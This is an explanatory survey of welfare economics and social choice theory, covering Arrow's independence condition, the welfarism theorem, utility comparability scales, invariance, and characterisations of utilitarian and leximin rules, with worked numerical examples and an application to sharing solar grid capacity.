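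This function does not satisfy independence. Compare K with L. Rosa gets more of both goods in K and Sam gets more of both in L, so she prefers K and he prefers L whatever their other tastes. With the tastes above, K scores 0.45 and L scores 0.40. Now suppose Sam comes to like a bottle only as much as a loaf. His six bottles in K become equivalent to three loaves and three bottles, so K's score falls to 0.30. L still scores 0.40, because Rosa is the worse off there and her tastes haven't changed. Society's ranking of K and L has reversed, although Rosa and Sam each rank the two as they did before. It reversed because of how Sam ranks his bundle in K against a third bundle, which under independence cannot affect the ranking of K and L.

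In 1979 Pazner proposed a weaker condition, which lets the ranking of two allocations depend on each person's whole indifference curve at each allocation. The reference-bundle function satisfies this condition. Samuelson never explained which of the critics' conditions his own 1977 example violated. Fleurbaey and Mongin think the misunderstandings would not have spread if he had.

A drawback of this function is that somebody has to choose the reference bundle, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose we value each person's bundle by the number of bottles, with no bread, that they would like just as much. In K, with the original tastes, Rosa's bundle is worth 14 bottles and Sam's is worth 6. In L, hers is worth 8 and his about 10.7. The smaller figure is now higher in L, so the ranking of K and L reverses again, this time with no change in anyone's preferences. The same problem arises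 with equivalent income, a measure economists use that has money as the yardstick.

### Is independence a reasonable demand?

Whether the reference-bundle function is acceptable therefore depends largely on the case for independence. Arrow's original argument for it was about elections. In a method that many clubs use, a voter's first choice among four candidates gets four points, the second three, and so on. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Then x wins with ten points to z's eight. If y dies and the voters rank the remaining three, x and z tie with seven points each, even though all three voters preferred x to y. Arrow thought the result should not depend on whether a candidate dies before or after polling day.

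The example is a good reason to dislike the club's method, but it doesn't quite support the condition in the theorem. When y dies, the list of candidates changes while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas independence compares two profiles of preferences over the same list. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, though others disagree.

A stronger argument for independence, which Arrow didn't use, is that voting methods without it are easy to manipulate. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence on this ground. Under a points system, for example, a voter can help her favourite by placing its strongest rival last, whatever she really thinks of the rival. The argument has much less force when an economist assesses a tax reform from data on what people buy, because most of those people aren't submitting a ranking they could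 falsify.

Arrow defended the condition in welfare economics with an example about bread and wine. Suppose people have agreed on a fair distribution in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow felt, as many people would, that wine-lovers should not get extra bread because of a taste that nobody can now satisfy. The reference-bundle function gives the same result if we take the reference from the goods that are left, because each person's fraction is then their share of the bread and an equal split scores highest. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Arrow's example concerns goods that no longer exist, and gives no reason to ignore how Sam ranks other mixtures of bread and wine while both are available.

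Arrow later came to agree partly with his critics. In 1967 he wrote that his independence condition was "stricter than desirable", since information about other alternatives might allow meaningful comparisons between people. By 1983 he accepted that Bergson functions without a dictator exist, and described rumours that his theorem had proved them self-contradictory as "quite confused".

### What the theorem does establish

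Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that neither Arrow's theorem nor its 1976 versions refuted Bergson and Samuelson. They think Samuelson was right about neutrality but argued his case badly. He kept praising independence as a condition for voting, although it leads to neutrality, and his examples with chocolates and apples each had only one good. If everyone simply wants more of that good, there is only one possible preference profile, so independence can't be violated.

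That observation also shows a limit of the theorem. Rosa and Sam can rank divisions of 125 loaves by the smaller share while breaking only one of the conditions, unrestricted domain. The conflict begins when tastes can differ, so that one person's bundle is no longer simply larger or smaller than the other's.

Sen's defence of Kemp and Ng is stronger when applied to the textbook version of W. He argued that if W takes only a vector of utility numbers, it must treat any two pairs of states with the same numbers alike, whatever else is true of them, and an impossibility follows unless the utilities are comparable between people. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that W can vary with the profile, as Samuelson wanted. But most economists after Graaff kept W fixed. For them, the theorem rules out any fixed W that respects weak Pareto, uses only separate, incomparable rankings and has no dictator.

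Fleurbaey and Mongin divide Arrow's independence condition into two restrictions. The first is that utilities carry no information except each person's own ranking, and the second is that only utilities in the two states being compared count. Dropping either restriction is enough to escape the theorem, and they see no obvious reason to prefer one escape to the other. Sen's framework drops the first by replacing rankings with utility functions that may be comparable between people. Approaches that use reference bundles drop the second. So a judgement about who should gain at whose expense needs more information than how each person ranks the two states, and whoever makes the judgement has to say where that information comes from.

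Fleurbaey and Mongin date the "official death" of welfare economics to 1976–79, when many economists accepted that Bergson functions must either compare utilities or be dictatorial. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that an uncritical borrowing of logical positivism led Arrow to impose independence and led the profession to read the theorem as a disturbing paradox. Mongin, in *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, is more sympathetic to the critics and cautiously concludes that the move from welfare economics to social choice theory was progress. He adds that economists sorted out the case against welfare economics only much later.

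## What must be comparable between people before their welfare can be added or ranked?

Arrow's rule takes people's rankings as its input, so it cannot use the fact that Rosa is worse off than Tess, or that she gains more than Sam loses. In 1970 Sen proposed the social welfare functional, which takes a profile of utility functions (U₁, …, Uₙ), one for each person, and returns a ranking of the social states. For Rosa, Sam and Tess, the input is each person's utility in states A, B and C, whereas Arrow's rule would use only their three rankings.

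D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a preparatory stage at which an observer chooses comparable utility functions for everyone, and they add that other observers may not agree with the choice. The theory starts after that stage and can identify which comparisons a way of ranking social states relies on, and so which comparisons the observer must be ready to defend.

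### One ranking of utility vectors

The central result about functionals is the welfarism theorem. It assumes at least three states and three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the functional returns a ranking for every possible profile of utility functions.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone has the same utility in two states, the states are equally good.
- Independence: if two profiles give everyone the same utilities in x and the same utilities in y, society ranks x against y the same way in both.

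A functional that meets all three conditions ranks states by a single ranking of utility vectors. If (4, 7, 10) ranks above (6, 6, 6) for one pair of states in one profile, it does so for every pair of states with those vectors, in every profile. No other feature of the states, such as how much wine people drink, can affect the ranking. This is welfarism, the view that social states should be ranked by individual welfare alone.

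To see why the theorem holds, suppose that x gives (4, 7, 10), y gives (6, 6, 6), and society ranks x higher. The hardest case is a profile in which the vectors are swapped, so that x gives (6, 6, 6) and y gives (4, 7, 10). The theorem implies that society must then rank y higher, and we can prove this in three steps using another state, t.

1. Let t also give (4, 7, 10). Nobody's utility in x or y has changed, so by independence x still ranks above y. By Pareto indifference t is as good as x, so t ranks above y as well.
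2. Let x now give (6, 6, 6), as y does. By independence t still ranks above y, and x is now as good as y, so t ranks above x.
3. Let y now give (4, 7, 10), as t does. By independence t still ranks above x, and y is now as good as t, so y ranks above x.

Unrestricted domain guarantees that the functional gives a ranking for every profile used in these steps. Similar steps extend the result to any other pair of states, so only the vectors matter. The ranking of vectors also has no cycles, because for any three vectors, some profile assigns them to three states, and society's ranking of those states is transitive.

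Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, distinguish the effects of the conditions. Pareto indifference alone yields a ranking of utility vectors for each profile, and the ranking may differ between profiles. Bergson and Samuelson's W was like this because it changed whenever the utility numbers did. Adding independence makes the ranking the same in every profile, which gives the fixed W found in textbooks. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, objects that the usual formal definition of welfarism is too narrow, because a planner who cares only about welfare need not maximise any ranking.

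The theorem also weakens Samuelson's objection about the chocolates. A rule that uses only preferences must treat a gift of one chocolate like a gift of all 100. With utility numbers, the two gifts lead to different utility vectors, so society can approve of one and reject the other, provided that the numbers can be meaningfully compared across people.

### What each scale makes meaningful

Different sets of numbers can describe the same facts about welfare, just as 1 kilogram and 1,000 grams describe the same mass. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call two profiles informationally equivalent if they differ only by a change the scale permits. A comparison is meaningful if it is true in all equivalent profiles or false in all of them. An invariance condition requires the functional to give the same ranking for equivalent profiles.

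In the table, a and aᵢ are positive numbers, b and bᵢ are any numbers, and φ and φᵢ are any increasing functions. A subscript means that the change may differ from person to person.

| Scale | Permitted change to Uᵢ | Comparisons it makes meaningful | Does the ranking by sum survive? | Does maximin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(Uᵢ) | Whether Rosa is better off in B than in A | No | No |
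| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ | Also whether Rosa gains more from A to B than from B to C | No | No |
| Cardinal, comparable units | aUᵢ + bᵢ | Also whether Rosa gains more than Sam loses | Yes | No |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(Uᵢ) | Whether Rosa is worse off than Sam, but not by how much | No | Yes |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | aUᵢ + b | Both whether Rosa gains more than Sam loses and whether she is worse off than he is | Yes | Yes |
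| Ratio scale | aUᵢ | Also whether Tess is twice as well off as Sam | Yes | Yes |

A utility scale that carries less information permits more changes, so fewer social welfare functions give the same ranking after every permitted change. States A, B and C have the utility vectors (1, 9, 14), (4, 7, 10) and (6, 6, 6), where the first number is Rosa's utility. Multiplying her utilities by ten reversed the ranking of the states by sum. Ranking by sum is therefore meaningful only if a unit of utility represents the same amount of welfare for Rosa as for Sam.

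If we instead add 20 to Rosa's original utilities, the totals become 44, 41 and 38. Their order is unchanged because each has risen by 20. But the lowest utilities are now 9, 7 and 6, so maximin ranks A first and C last, the reverse of its original ranking. Maximin depends on who is worse off, which can change when a constant is added to only one person's utilities, whereas ranking by the sum depends only on the sizes of gains and losses.

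Maximin, unlike the sum, does not depend on the size of utility differences. If we replace everyone's utility by its logarithm, the order of utility levels stays the same, so maximin still ranks C first. But the sum of the logarithms ranks states in the same order as the product of the original utilities, so it puts B first, although the original sum put A first.

The product has a different weakness, because its ranking depends on where each person's zero point is set. Multiplying Rosa's utilities by ten multiplies all three products by ten and does not change their order, but adding 20 to her utilities gives products of 2,646, 1,680 and 936, which puts A first. Anyone who uses the product must therefore justify a zero point for each person, but does not need a common unit.

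These are the minimum comparisons each function needs, and someone who uses a function may accept others too. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, discusses a warning about this from the philosopher Isaac Levi. A utilitarian can agree that Rosa is worse off than Tess and still think this irrelevant. The next section explains which further principles lead from these scales to a particular function.

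### Why cardinal utility alone does not help

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when we measure how much each person gains but don't compare welfare between people. Nebel gives a short version of the argument.

Suppose society must rank B against C. By the welfarism theorem it may use only the two utility vectors, which give Rosa 4 and 6. On a non-comparable cardinal scale, we may replace each of her utilities U with aU + b, where a is positive. With a = 49.5 and b = −197, her 4 and 6 become 1 and 100. Since a straight line passes through any two points, we can turn 4 and 6 into any two numbers of which the second is higher. We can do the same for Sam and Tess, choosing a and b separately for each. The only information left in Rosa's numbers is that she prefers C. Society therefore has only the information that Arrow's rule had, and weak Pareto again makes somebody a dictator.

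Cardinal utility adds information only about three or more states. Rosa gains 3 units from A to B and 2 from B to C, and the 3 to 2 ratio stays the same under every permitted change to her utility scale. But the ratio depends on A, so independence rules out using it to choose between B and C. That leaves the same two options as before, which are to compare people or to let some further state, such as a worst case, influence the ranking.

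### A change of unit or a change in people's lives?

Invariance conditions seem hard to reject. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends them by arguing that equivalent numbers represent the same facts about welfare. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of Adler's work, compares breaking them to being willing to run a distance given in miles but not the same distance in kilometres. On a ratio scale, doubling every number gives equivalent numbers, so the condition requires that if (2, 2) ranks above (1, 4), then (4, 4) ranks above (2, 8).

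Sen noted in 1977 that this requirement covers two different cases in which everyone's welfare numbers double. Either the unit of measurement was halved, or everyone became twice as well off. It would be absurd for the ranking to change in the first case, but it might reasonably change in the second.

Morreau and Weymark give an example in which the difference matters. Suppose utility is life expectancy, and state x gives two people 40 and 70 years while state y gives them 50 each. An official thinks everyone should be able to expect at least 25 years. She ranks states by total years if everyone in both states reaches that minimum, and otherwise by the shorter life. She chooses x because its total is 110 years and y's is 100.

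Now suppose disease halves every life expectancy. State x gives 20 and 35 years, y gives 25 and 25, and the official chooses y. If a clerk records these shorter lives in half-years, the figures become (40, 70) and (50, 50). These are the same numbers Sen's functional received before the disease, so by independence it must rank x first. But switching from years to half-years should not change the official's choice of y. Her policy doesn't favour any unit, since 25 years and 50 half-years are the same minimum, yet no functional of Sen's kind can express it.

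Their remedy is to make the scale part of the input, so that Pareto indifference and independence apply only between profiles on the same scale. Each scale then has its own ranking of utility vectors, and invariance requires only that these rankings be translations of one another. One can choose any ranking for the starting scale, so invariance can no longer help to single out a function.

### What the conditions exclude

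On a ratio scale, the stricter condition excludes the official's policy and any other that gives special weight to people below a minimum above zero, as well as views on which absolute gaps matter. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described the settlement of the French strikes of May 1968, which raised all pay by the same percentage. Labourers went from £80 a month to £90 and executives from £800 to £900. The radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown. Someone who feels the same way about gaps in welfare may change their ranking of two states when everyone's welfare doubles.

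Prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, also conflicts with the condition when welfare can be negative as well as positive. Nebel proves this for versions in which small changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking. Suppose four people all have zero welfare, and a gain of 1 for one of them exactly offsets a loss of ½ for another. Then (1, −½, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).

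Invariance lets us double everything, so (2, −1, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Prioritarians approve of transfers from better-off to worse-off people, so they must think it better still to move one unit from the first person to the third and half a unit from the fourth to the second. The result, (1, −½, 1, −½), must therefore be better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But it is also the result of making the original trade twice, once between the first two people and once between the last two. Unaffected people have no influence on a prioritarian ranking, so each trade leaves things equally good, and (1, −½, 1, −½) must be exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

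Nebel finds the prioritarian principles more convincing than the invariance condition, and he thinks the mistake is to treat welfare levels as plain numbers. One could instead take the conflict between the principles and the condition as a refutation of prioritarianism.

### Welfare with units

Physicists write that a mass equals 5 kg, not 5, and the equation still holds with 5,000 g in place of 5 kg. Nebel proposes treating welfare the same way, so that a functional takes (1 util, 2 utils) rather than (1, 2), where a util is an arbitrary unit. Some functions then need constants that also have units.

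He illustrates this with trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, and Bob grows two trees for 21 months each. Bob's trees are taller on average, at about 3.4 metres to Ann's 3. If every tree grows for twelve times as long, Ann's are taller on average. This reversal doesn't show that the year is the only correct unit of time, because the law of growth contains a constant, the doubling time, which can be written as one year or twelve months.

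A prioritarian function can work in the same way. The Kolm–Pollak function adds up −e^(−w/c), where w is a person's welfare and c is a constant amount of welfare. If c is 1 util, the total is −0.736 when two people have 1 util each and −0.742 when they have ½ and 2, so the equal distribution is better. Halving everyone's welfare changes the totals to −1.213 and −1.147, so the unequal distribution becomes better, which violates the invariance condition. But changing the unit rescales c along with w, so the ranking stays the same.

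This approach has an advantage over making the scale part of the input, because a single function is enough once units are attached. Nebel objects that Morreau and Weymark's remedy needs a new function for every scale, which seems to give up the search for one function that works on all of them.

Adler asks anyone who breaks the condition what further information about welfare there could be once levels, differences and ratios are the same. Nebel answers that levels and differences are not the same when everyone's welfare really doubles. Someone who wants water to boil cares whether it is above 100°C, but that does not make the Celsius degree a natural unit.

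A better reply is that the function needs a constant that we may have no independent reason to believe in. Nebel grants that this may count against a function, but he points out that physicists accept a gravitational constant because their best theory requires one. The analogy is limited because physicists can measure the gravitational constant, whereas the only evidence for a value of c is people's judgements about particular distributions. That doesn't make the function meaningless, but its user has one more ethical choice to defend.

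In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel extends the argument to scales that allow no comparisons between people. One rule gives each person a threshold on their own scale and ranks states by how many people are above their thresholds. Rosa's preference breaks ties, then Sam's, then Tess's. If the thresholds are 3 for Rosa, 8 for Sam and 12 for Tess, two people are above their thresholds in A, one in B and one in C. A ranks first even though Rosa likes it least, so she is not a dictator. The rule uses only the thresholds and each person's own ranking of states, and Nebel concludes that a lack of comparisons alone does not produce Arrow's problem.

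He denies that the rule compares people, since we can note that one object is above boiling point and another weighs less than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight. Still, lowering Sam's threshold from 8 to 6 would put B first. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore decides whose gains take priority, which is much the same as making an interpersonal comparison.

Nebel derives all the standard invariance conditions from one principle, that a ranking should not change under any transformation that preserves every relation among welfare levels. He thinks a theory that satisfies this principle is better, other things being equal, but that one can reasonably reject the principle without being confused.

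### Where a common unit might come from

None of this explains how anyone could know that two people's utilities share a unit. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to show how, using only people's preferences. Suppose each person's utility can be written as a number of pounds plus some function of everything else they have. An extra pound then adds exactly 1 to everybody's utility, so the pound serves as a common outside standard. Caradonna and Raines extend this to any consistent way of changing an allocation by a set amount, such as increasing everything in it by the same percentage. They prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons of this kind, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add up the utilities.

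Some groups of preferences have no common unit. Others have several, and adding up utilities in different units can rank distributions differently, so choosing a unit takes a further economic or ethical argument. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their units measure what people feel. An extra pound may add 1 to the utility of both a rich man and a poor man without doing them the same amount of good.

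### Sharing out a power line

Engineers have recently applied this framework to automated systems that share out electricity, water or road space. Such systems often minimise the sum of their users' costs, which assumes that units of cost are comparable between users. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, propose that designers first decide which comparisons they can defend and then choose a matching objective. If units are comparable, they can minimise the sum. If only levels are comparable, they can minimise the largest individual cost. If neither is comparable, they can maximise the product of everyone's gains over a fixed benchmark.

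The choice also affects the price of anarchy, which engineers use to measure efficiency by comparing the outcome when everyone acts selfishly with the best possible outcome. In an example from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes this measure when welfare is a sum, but not when it is a product.

Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, apply the approach to rooftop solar panels. On a sunny day, the local grid may not be able to take all the power households could generate, so the operator must limit some of them. They think a household can value two extra kilowatts above one, but that nobody knows whether a kilowatt is worth as much to one household as to another. They therefore choose the non-comparable cardinal scale. Under independence, that scale allows only dictatorships,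 so they relax independence and add two reference points for each household, a fallback and a best case.

The rule named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky measures what fraction of the way each household has moved from its fallback to its best case, and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. Changing the unit or zero point of a household's welfare scale doesn't change its fraction. Several existing schemes for limiting solar power are versions of this rule with different reference points.

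Suppose Rosa's panels could generate 8 kW and Sam's 4 kW, each household uses 3 kW, and the grid can take only 3 kW from the two of them, so they can generate 9 kW in all. If the fallback is no generation and the best case is full generation, each household generates 75 per cent of what it could. Rosa then generates 6 kW and exports 3 kW, while Sam generates 3 kW and exports nothing. If the fallback is instead generating only what the household uses, each exports half of its possible surplus, so Rosa generates 5.5 kW and Sam 3.5 kW. The reference points are presented as choices that an operator can state openly and defend. Those choices take the place of a comparison between Rosa and Sam, because the rule treats equal fractions as equally good treatment.

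Relaxing independence also means that a change to one option can alter how two others rank. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that divides each user's cost by the range of costs that user faces across all the options. Two users have costs of (2, 4) under option x, (4, 2) under y and (3, 3) under z, so x and y tie. If only the costs under z change, to (1, 8), x beats y. The curtailment rule can be influenced in a similar way. If Sam persuaded the operator that his panels can generate 6 kW instead of 4, the first version of the rule would raise his limit from 3 kW to almost 3.9 kW and lower Rosa's by the same amount.

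## Which principles lead to the sum, and which to the worst off?

If both gains and levels are comparable between people, the sum, maximin and leximin are all usable, along with many other functions. To narrow the choice, theorists add principles and prove that only one function, or one small family, satisfies them all. They call such a result a characterisation. The principles below apply directly to utility vectors, so they presuppose welfarism.

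### Pareto, anonymity and the sum

Theorists call the Pareto principle strong Pareto to distinguish it from weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains and is the condition in Arrow's theorem. Maximin satisfies only weak Pareto, because it ranks (1, 9, 14) and (1, 9, 15) equally.

d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, defends both versions on the ground that the utility numbers already reflect everything that should influence the choice, perhaps including envy and fairness. Raising all of them must then be an improvement. That proviso matters. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers imagine people who own something jointly and have equal claims to what it yields. If one owner is so altruistic that he wants the others to have more, everyone may prefer an unequal split, yet an observer might hesitate to call it better. One response is to correct his preferences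 before using them in the ranking.

Anonymity expresses impartiality by requiring that swapping people's utilities make no difference, so (4, 7, 10) is as good as (10, 4, 7). Someone might reject it because one person has earned their position or another was promised theirs, though a welfarist would have to fit such claims into the utility numbers.

Anonymity is also of no use without some comparison between people. Suppose Rosa and Sam have separate cardinal scales, so that we can rescale each person's utilities without changing how distributions are ranked. By anonymity, (1, 9) is as good as (9, 1). If we rescale so that Rosa's 1 stays at 1 and her 9 becomes 5, while Sam's 9 stays at 9 and his 1 becomes 2, then (1, 9) is as good as (5, 2). A different rescaling makes (1, 9) as good as (6, 3). Then (5, 2) and (6, 3) are equally good, which contradicts weak Pareto because both people are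 better off in (6, 3).

If only gains and losses are comparable across people, the ranking must not change when we add a different constant to each person's utilities. The utilitarian sum is the only ranking that meets this condition along with weak Pareto and anonymity. The mathematician John Milnor devised the argument in 1954 for decisions under uncertainty, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) adapted it to welfare in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*.

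The main step is to show that two states with equal totals are equally good. For example, (1, 9, 14) and (11, 6, 7) both add up to 24.

| Step | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 9, 14) | (11, 6, 7) |
| Reorder from lowest to highest | (1, 9, 14) | (6, 7, 11) |
| Subtract 1 from Rosa, 7 from Sam and 11 from Tess | (0, 2, 3) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Reorder | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Subtract 3 from Tess | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
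| Reorder | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

By anonymity, reordering the welfare levels within a state does not affect the comparison. Each subtraction takes the same amount from a person in both states, so it only shifts that person's welfare scale and also leaves the comparison unchanged. The two vectors end up identical, so the original states must be equally good. With n people, the procedure takes at most n rounds.

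If the totals differ, adding weak Pareto shows that the larger total is better. The vector (1, 9, 14) has 6 more units than (6, 6, 6). Taking 2 units from each person gives (−1, 7, 12), which has the same total as (6, 6, 6) and is therefore equally good. Everyone is better off in (1, 9, 14) than in (−1, 7, 12), so (1, 9, 14) is better than (6, 6, 6).

The argument implies that (1, 3) and (2, 2) are equally good. Subtracting 1 from Rosa's utility and 2 from Sam's in both states gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. On this argument, equality of utility has no value in itself. Anyone who prefers (2, 2) will object to the subtraction, because it removes the information that Rosa was worse off than Sam in the first state. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum's indifference to how utility is distributed comes from the invariance condition. They add that diminishing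 marginal utility can still lead the sum to favour equal incomes for people who differ only in name.

Without anonymity, the same conditions require ranking distributions by a weighted sum of people's welfare, at least when the weighted sums differ. Some weights may be zero, and if only one person has a nonzero weight, that person is a dictator.

### Separability and sums of transformed utilities

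Suppose a policy would raise Rosa's utility from 4 to 5, lower Sam's from 9 to 6, and leave Tess's unchanged. Under separability, Tess's utility can't affect how the policy ranks against the status quo. Maximin violates this principle. If Tess has 10, the policy raises the lowest utility from 4 to 5, so maximin ranks it above the status quo. If she has 1, the lowest utility is 1 either way, so maximin ranks the two equally. With only two people, strong Pareto already implies separability, so separability adds a requirement only when there are at least three.

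The principle is convenient because it lets an official assess a bus route without finding out how people in another country are doing. An egalitarian may still object that it matters whether Rosa would be the only person who is worst off, which depends on how well off Tess is.

Blackorby and colleagues derive separability from the much weaker premise that when people's lives are over and a choice cannot change them, their welfare should not affect the choice. They also assume that two states are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime utility in both, whenever they live. If the members of any group unaffected by a policy had the same lifetime utilities but had lived and died before everyone else was born, then by the first premise their welfare should not affect the choice. By the second premise, this change in dates makes no difference to the value of any state, so their welfare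 should not affect the choice in the original case either.

An egalitarian can avoid this conclusion by holding that inequality matters only between people who are alive at the same time. They must then give up the second premise, because the dates of people's lives would matter even when nobody's lifetime utility changed.

The next condition, continuity, requires that if one state ranks at least as high as another throughout a series of ever smaller adjustments to people's utilities, it must still do so at the point the series approaches. Leximin violates this. It ranks (4 + e, 5) above (4, 100) for every positive e, but at e = 0 it ranks (4, 100) above (4, 5). In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers present continuity as a safeguard against slight errors in measuring utility. Someone who gives the worst off absolute priority has little reason to accept it, because on that view even a tiny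 gain to the worst off is decisive.

With at least three people, strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability leave only rankings by a sum of the form

g(U₁) + g(U₂) + … + g(Uₙ),

where g is a continuous, increasing function and is the same for everyone. Blackorby and colleagues call such rankings generalised utilitarian. They derive the result from theorems by the economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman about when a function splits into separate terms.

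The role of separability is easiest to see in trades between people. Suppose somebody's ranking meets the four conditions and treats each of these changes as exactly neutral:

- Rosa rises from 1 to 4 while Sam falls from 16 to 9.
- Rosa rises from 4 to 9 while Sam falls from 16 to 9.
- Rosa rises from 1 to 4 while Tess falls from 25 to 16.

Separability means that each judgement holds whatever the third person's utility is. The first judgement makes (1, 16, 25) as good as (4, 9, 25). The third makes (1, 16, 25) as good as (4, 16, 16), and the second makes (4, 16, 16) as good as (9, 9, 16). Therefore (4, 9, 25) is as good as (9, 9, 16). Sam has 9 in both, so Rosa's rise from 4 to 9 exactly makes up for Tess's fall from 25 to 16.

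Rosa's two rises, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9, therefore have the same value whether the offsetting loss falls on Sam or Tess. We can count each rise as one unit of g and keep marking equal steps along her welfare scale. Continuity lets us make the steps as small as we like, which fills in the whole curve of g, and strong Pareto ensures that the curve rises. By anonymity, the same curve applies to everyone. In this example, g is the square root.

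The theorem does not fix the shape of g. If g is a straight line, the result is the utilitarian sum. If g flattens as welfare rises, gains for the worse off get more weight, and if it steepens, gains for the better off do.

Full cardinal comparability removes this freedom, as Maskin showed in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978). The ranking must then stay the same when everyone's unit or zero point changes in the same way. Summing the square roots of utilities fails this test. It ranks (1, 16) and (4, 9) as equally good, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. If we add 9 to every utility, the vectors become (10, 25) and (13, 18), and the sums of the roots are about 8.16 and 7.85, so the first now ranks higher.

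If adding the same amount to everyone's welfare must never change the ranking, the relative sizes of g's increments must stay the same when we shift them all along the welfare scale. Only straight lines and exponential curves have this property. With an exponential curve, the ranking can change when we change the unit of welfare, as it did under the Kolm–Pollak function when everyone's welfare halved. If the ranking must also stay the same when the unit changes, g must be a straight line, so we rank distributions by the plain sum.

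Maskin mentions that Sen doubted the invariance condition because there may be a level of utility below which "misery dominates", much like the 25-year minimum in Morreau and Weymark's example. Someone who shares this doubt can accept the other four principles and keep a curved g.

### What remains without continuity

Since continuity was the least ethical of the principles, it is natural to ask what happens without it. In their 1977 article, d'Aspremont and Gevers had left open which rules other than the sum and leximin meet the remaining principles when both gains and levels are comparable. Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, gave the answer. With at least three people, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and full cardinal comparability leave only three possibilities:

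- leximin;
- leximax, which ranks states by the best-off person and breaks ties by the next best-off, and so on;
- rules that agree with the utilitarian sum whenever two totals differ.

Rules of the last kind can break ties differently. One might rank (7, 7, 7) above (4, 7, 10), which has the same total, because the worst-off person does better. But not every way of breaking ties satisfies the conditions.

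Another principle, minimal equity, eliminates leximax. Suppose Rosa and Sam have welfare levels (1, 10) in one state and (4, 7) in another. Sam is better off in both, but he prefers the first state and she prefers the second. Minimal equity requires that in at least one conflict of this kind, the state the worse-off person prefers rank at least as high as the other. A ranking violates this only if it places the better-off person's preferred state higher in every such conflict, as leximax does.

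The full proof of the theorem is long, but a shorter argument shows why no compromise survives. Suppose a rule values a gain to the worse off of two people twice as much as an equal gain to the other. Under full cardinal comparability, this exchange rate must be the same for every pair of unequal levels, because a common change of scale can turn any such pair into any other. Under separability, it also cannot depend on anyone else's welfare. Now start from (4, 10, 20). Taking 2 from the third person and giving 1 to the first yields (5, 10, 18), which is equally good under the rule. Taking 2 from the second person and giving 1 to the first, then taking 4 from the third and giving 2 to the second, yields (5, 10, 16), which is also equally good under the rule. But (5, 10, 18) is better than (5, 10, 16) for the third person and worse for no one, so the rule should rank it higher. The same contradiction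 arises for every finite, positive exchange rate except one to one, which gives the sum.

1. Give Rosa 1 unit and take 2 from Sam. The result, (5, 8, 20), is equally good.
2. Give Sam 2 units and take 4 from Tess. The result, (5, 10, 16), is equally good too.
3. Go back to the start, give Rosa 1 unit and take 2 directly from Tess. The result, (5, 10, 18), is also as good as (4, 10, 20).

So (5, 10, 16) and (5, 10, 18) are equally good, which violates strong Pareto. The same conflict arises with any other finite exchange rate except one to one. If the rate is k, a gain of one unit for Rosa offsets a loss of k² units for Tess when the trade goes through Sam, and k units when it is direct. The two agree only if k = 1, which gives the sum. Leximin and leximax avoid this conflict because they allow no exchange rate.

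A rule can avoid the contradiction by giving double weight only to the worst-off person in the whole society, but it then violates separability. Suppose Rosa's welfare rises from 4 to 6 and Sam's falls from 9 to 6. If Tess has 10, the score rises from 27 to 28. If Tess has 1, she is the worst off, and the score falls from 15 to 14. Rules that use the Gini index violate separability in a similar way, while those that use a curved g give up full cardinal comparability instead. Any rule with moderate concern for the worse off must give up a condition of this kind.

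### Hammond's route to leximin

Comparisons of welfare levels alone can also single out a rule. Suppose we can tell who is worse off than whom but cannot compare the sizes of gains. Consider a move from (4, 10) to (5, 8) and a move from (4, 1000) to (4.001, 5). In both, the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and their order stays the same. We must judge both moves the same way, because we can turn the four levels in the first into the four in the second by rescaling welfare without changing the order of the levels.

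The rule cannot rank (4, 10) and (5, 8) as equally good. If it did, it would also rank (4, 10) and (6, 8) as equally good, because the levels come in the same order and only their order counts. But (6, 8) is better than (5, 8) by strong Pareto. The rule must therefore favor the worse-off person in every such conflict or the better-off person in every one, and minimal equity excludes the second option. D'Aspremont and Gevers used this argument to show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity when only levels of welfare can be compared.

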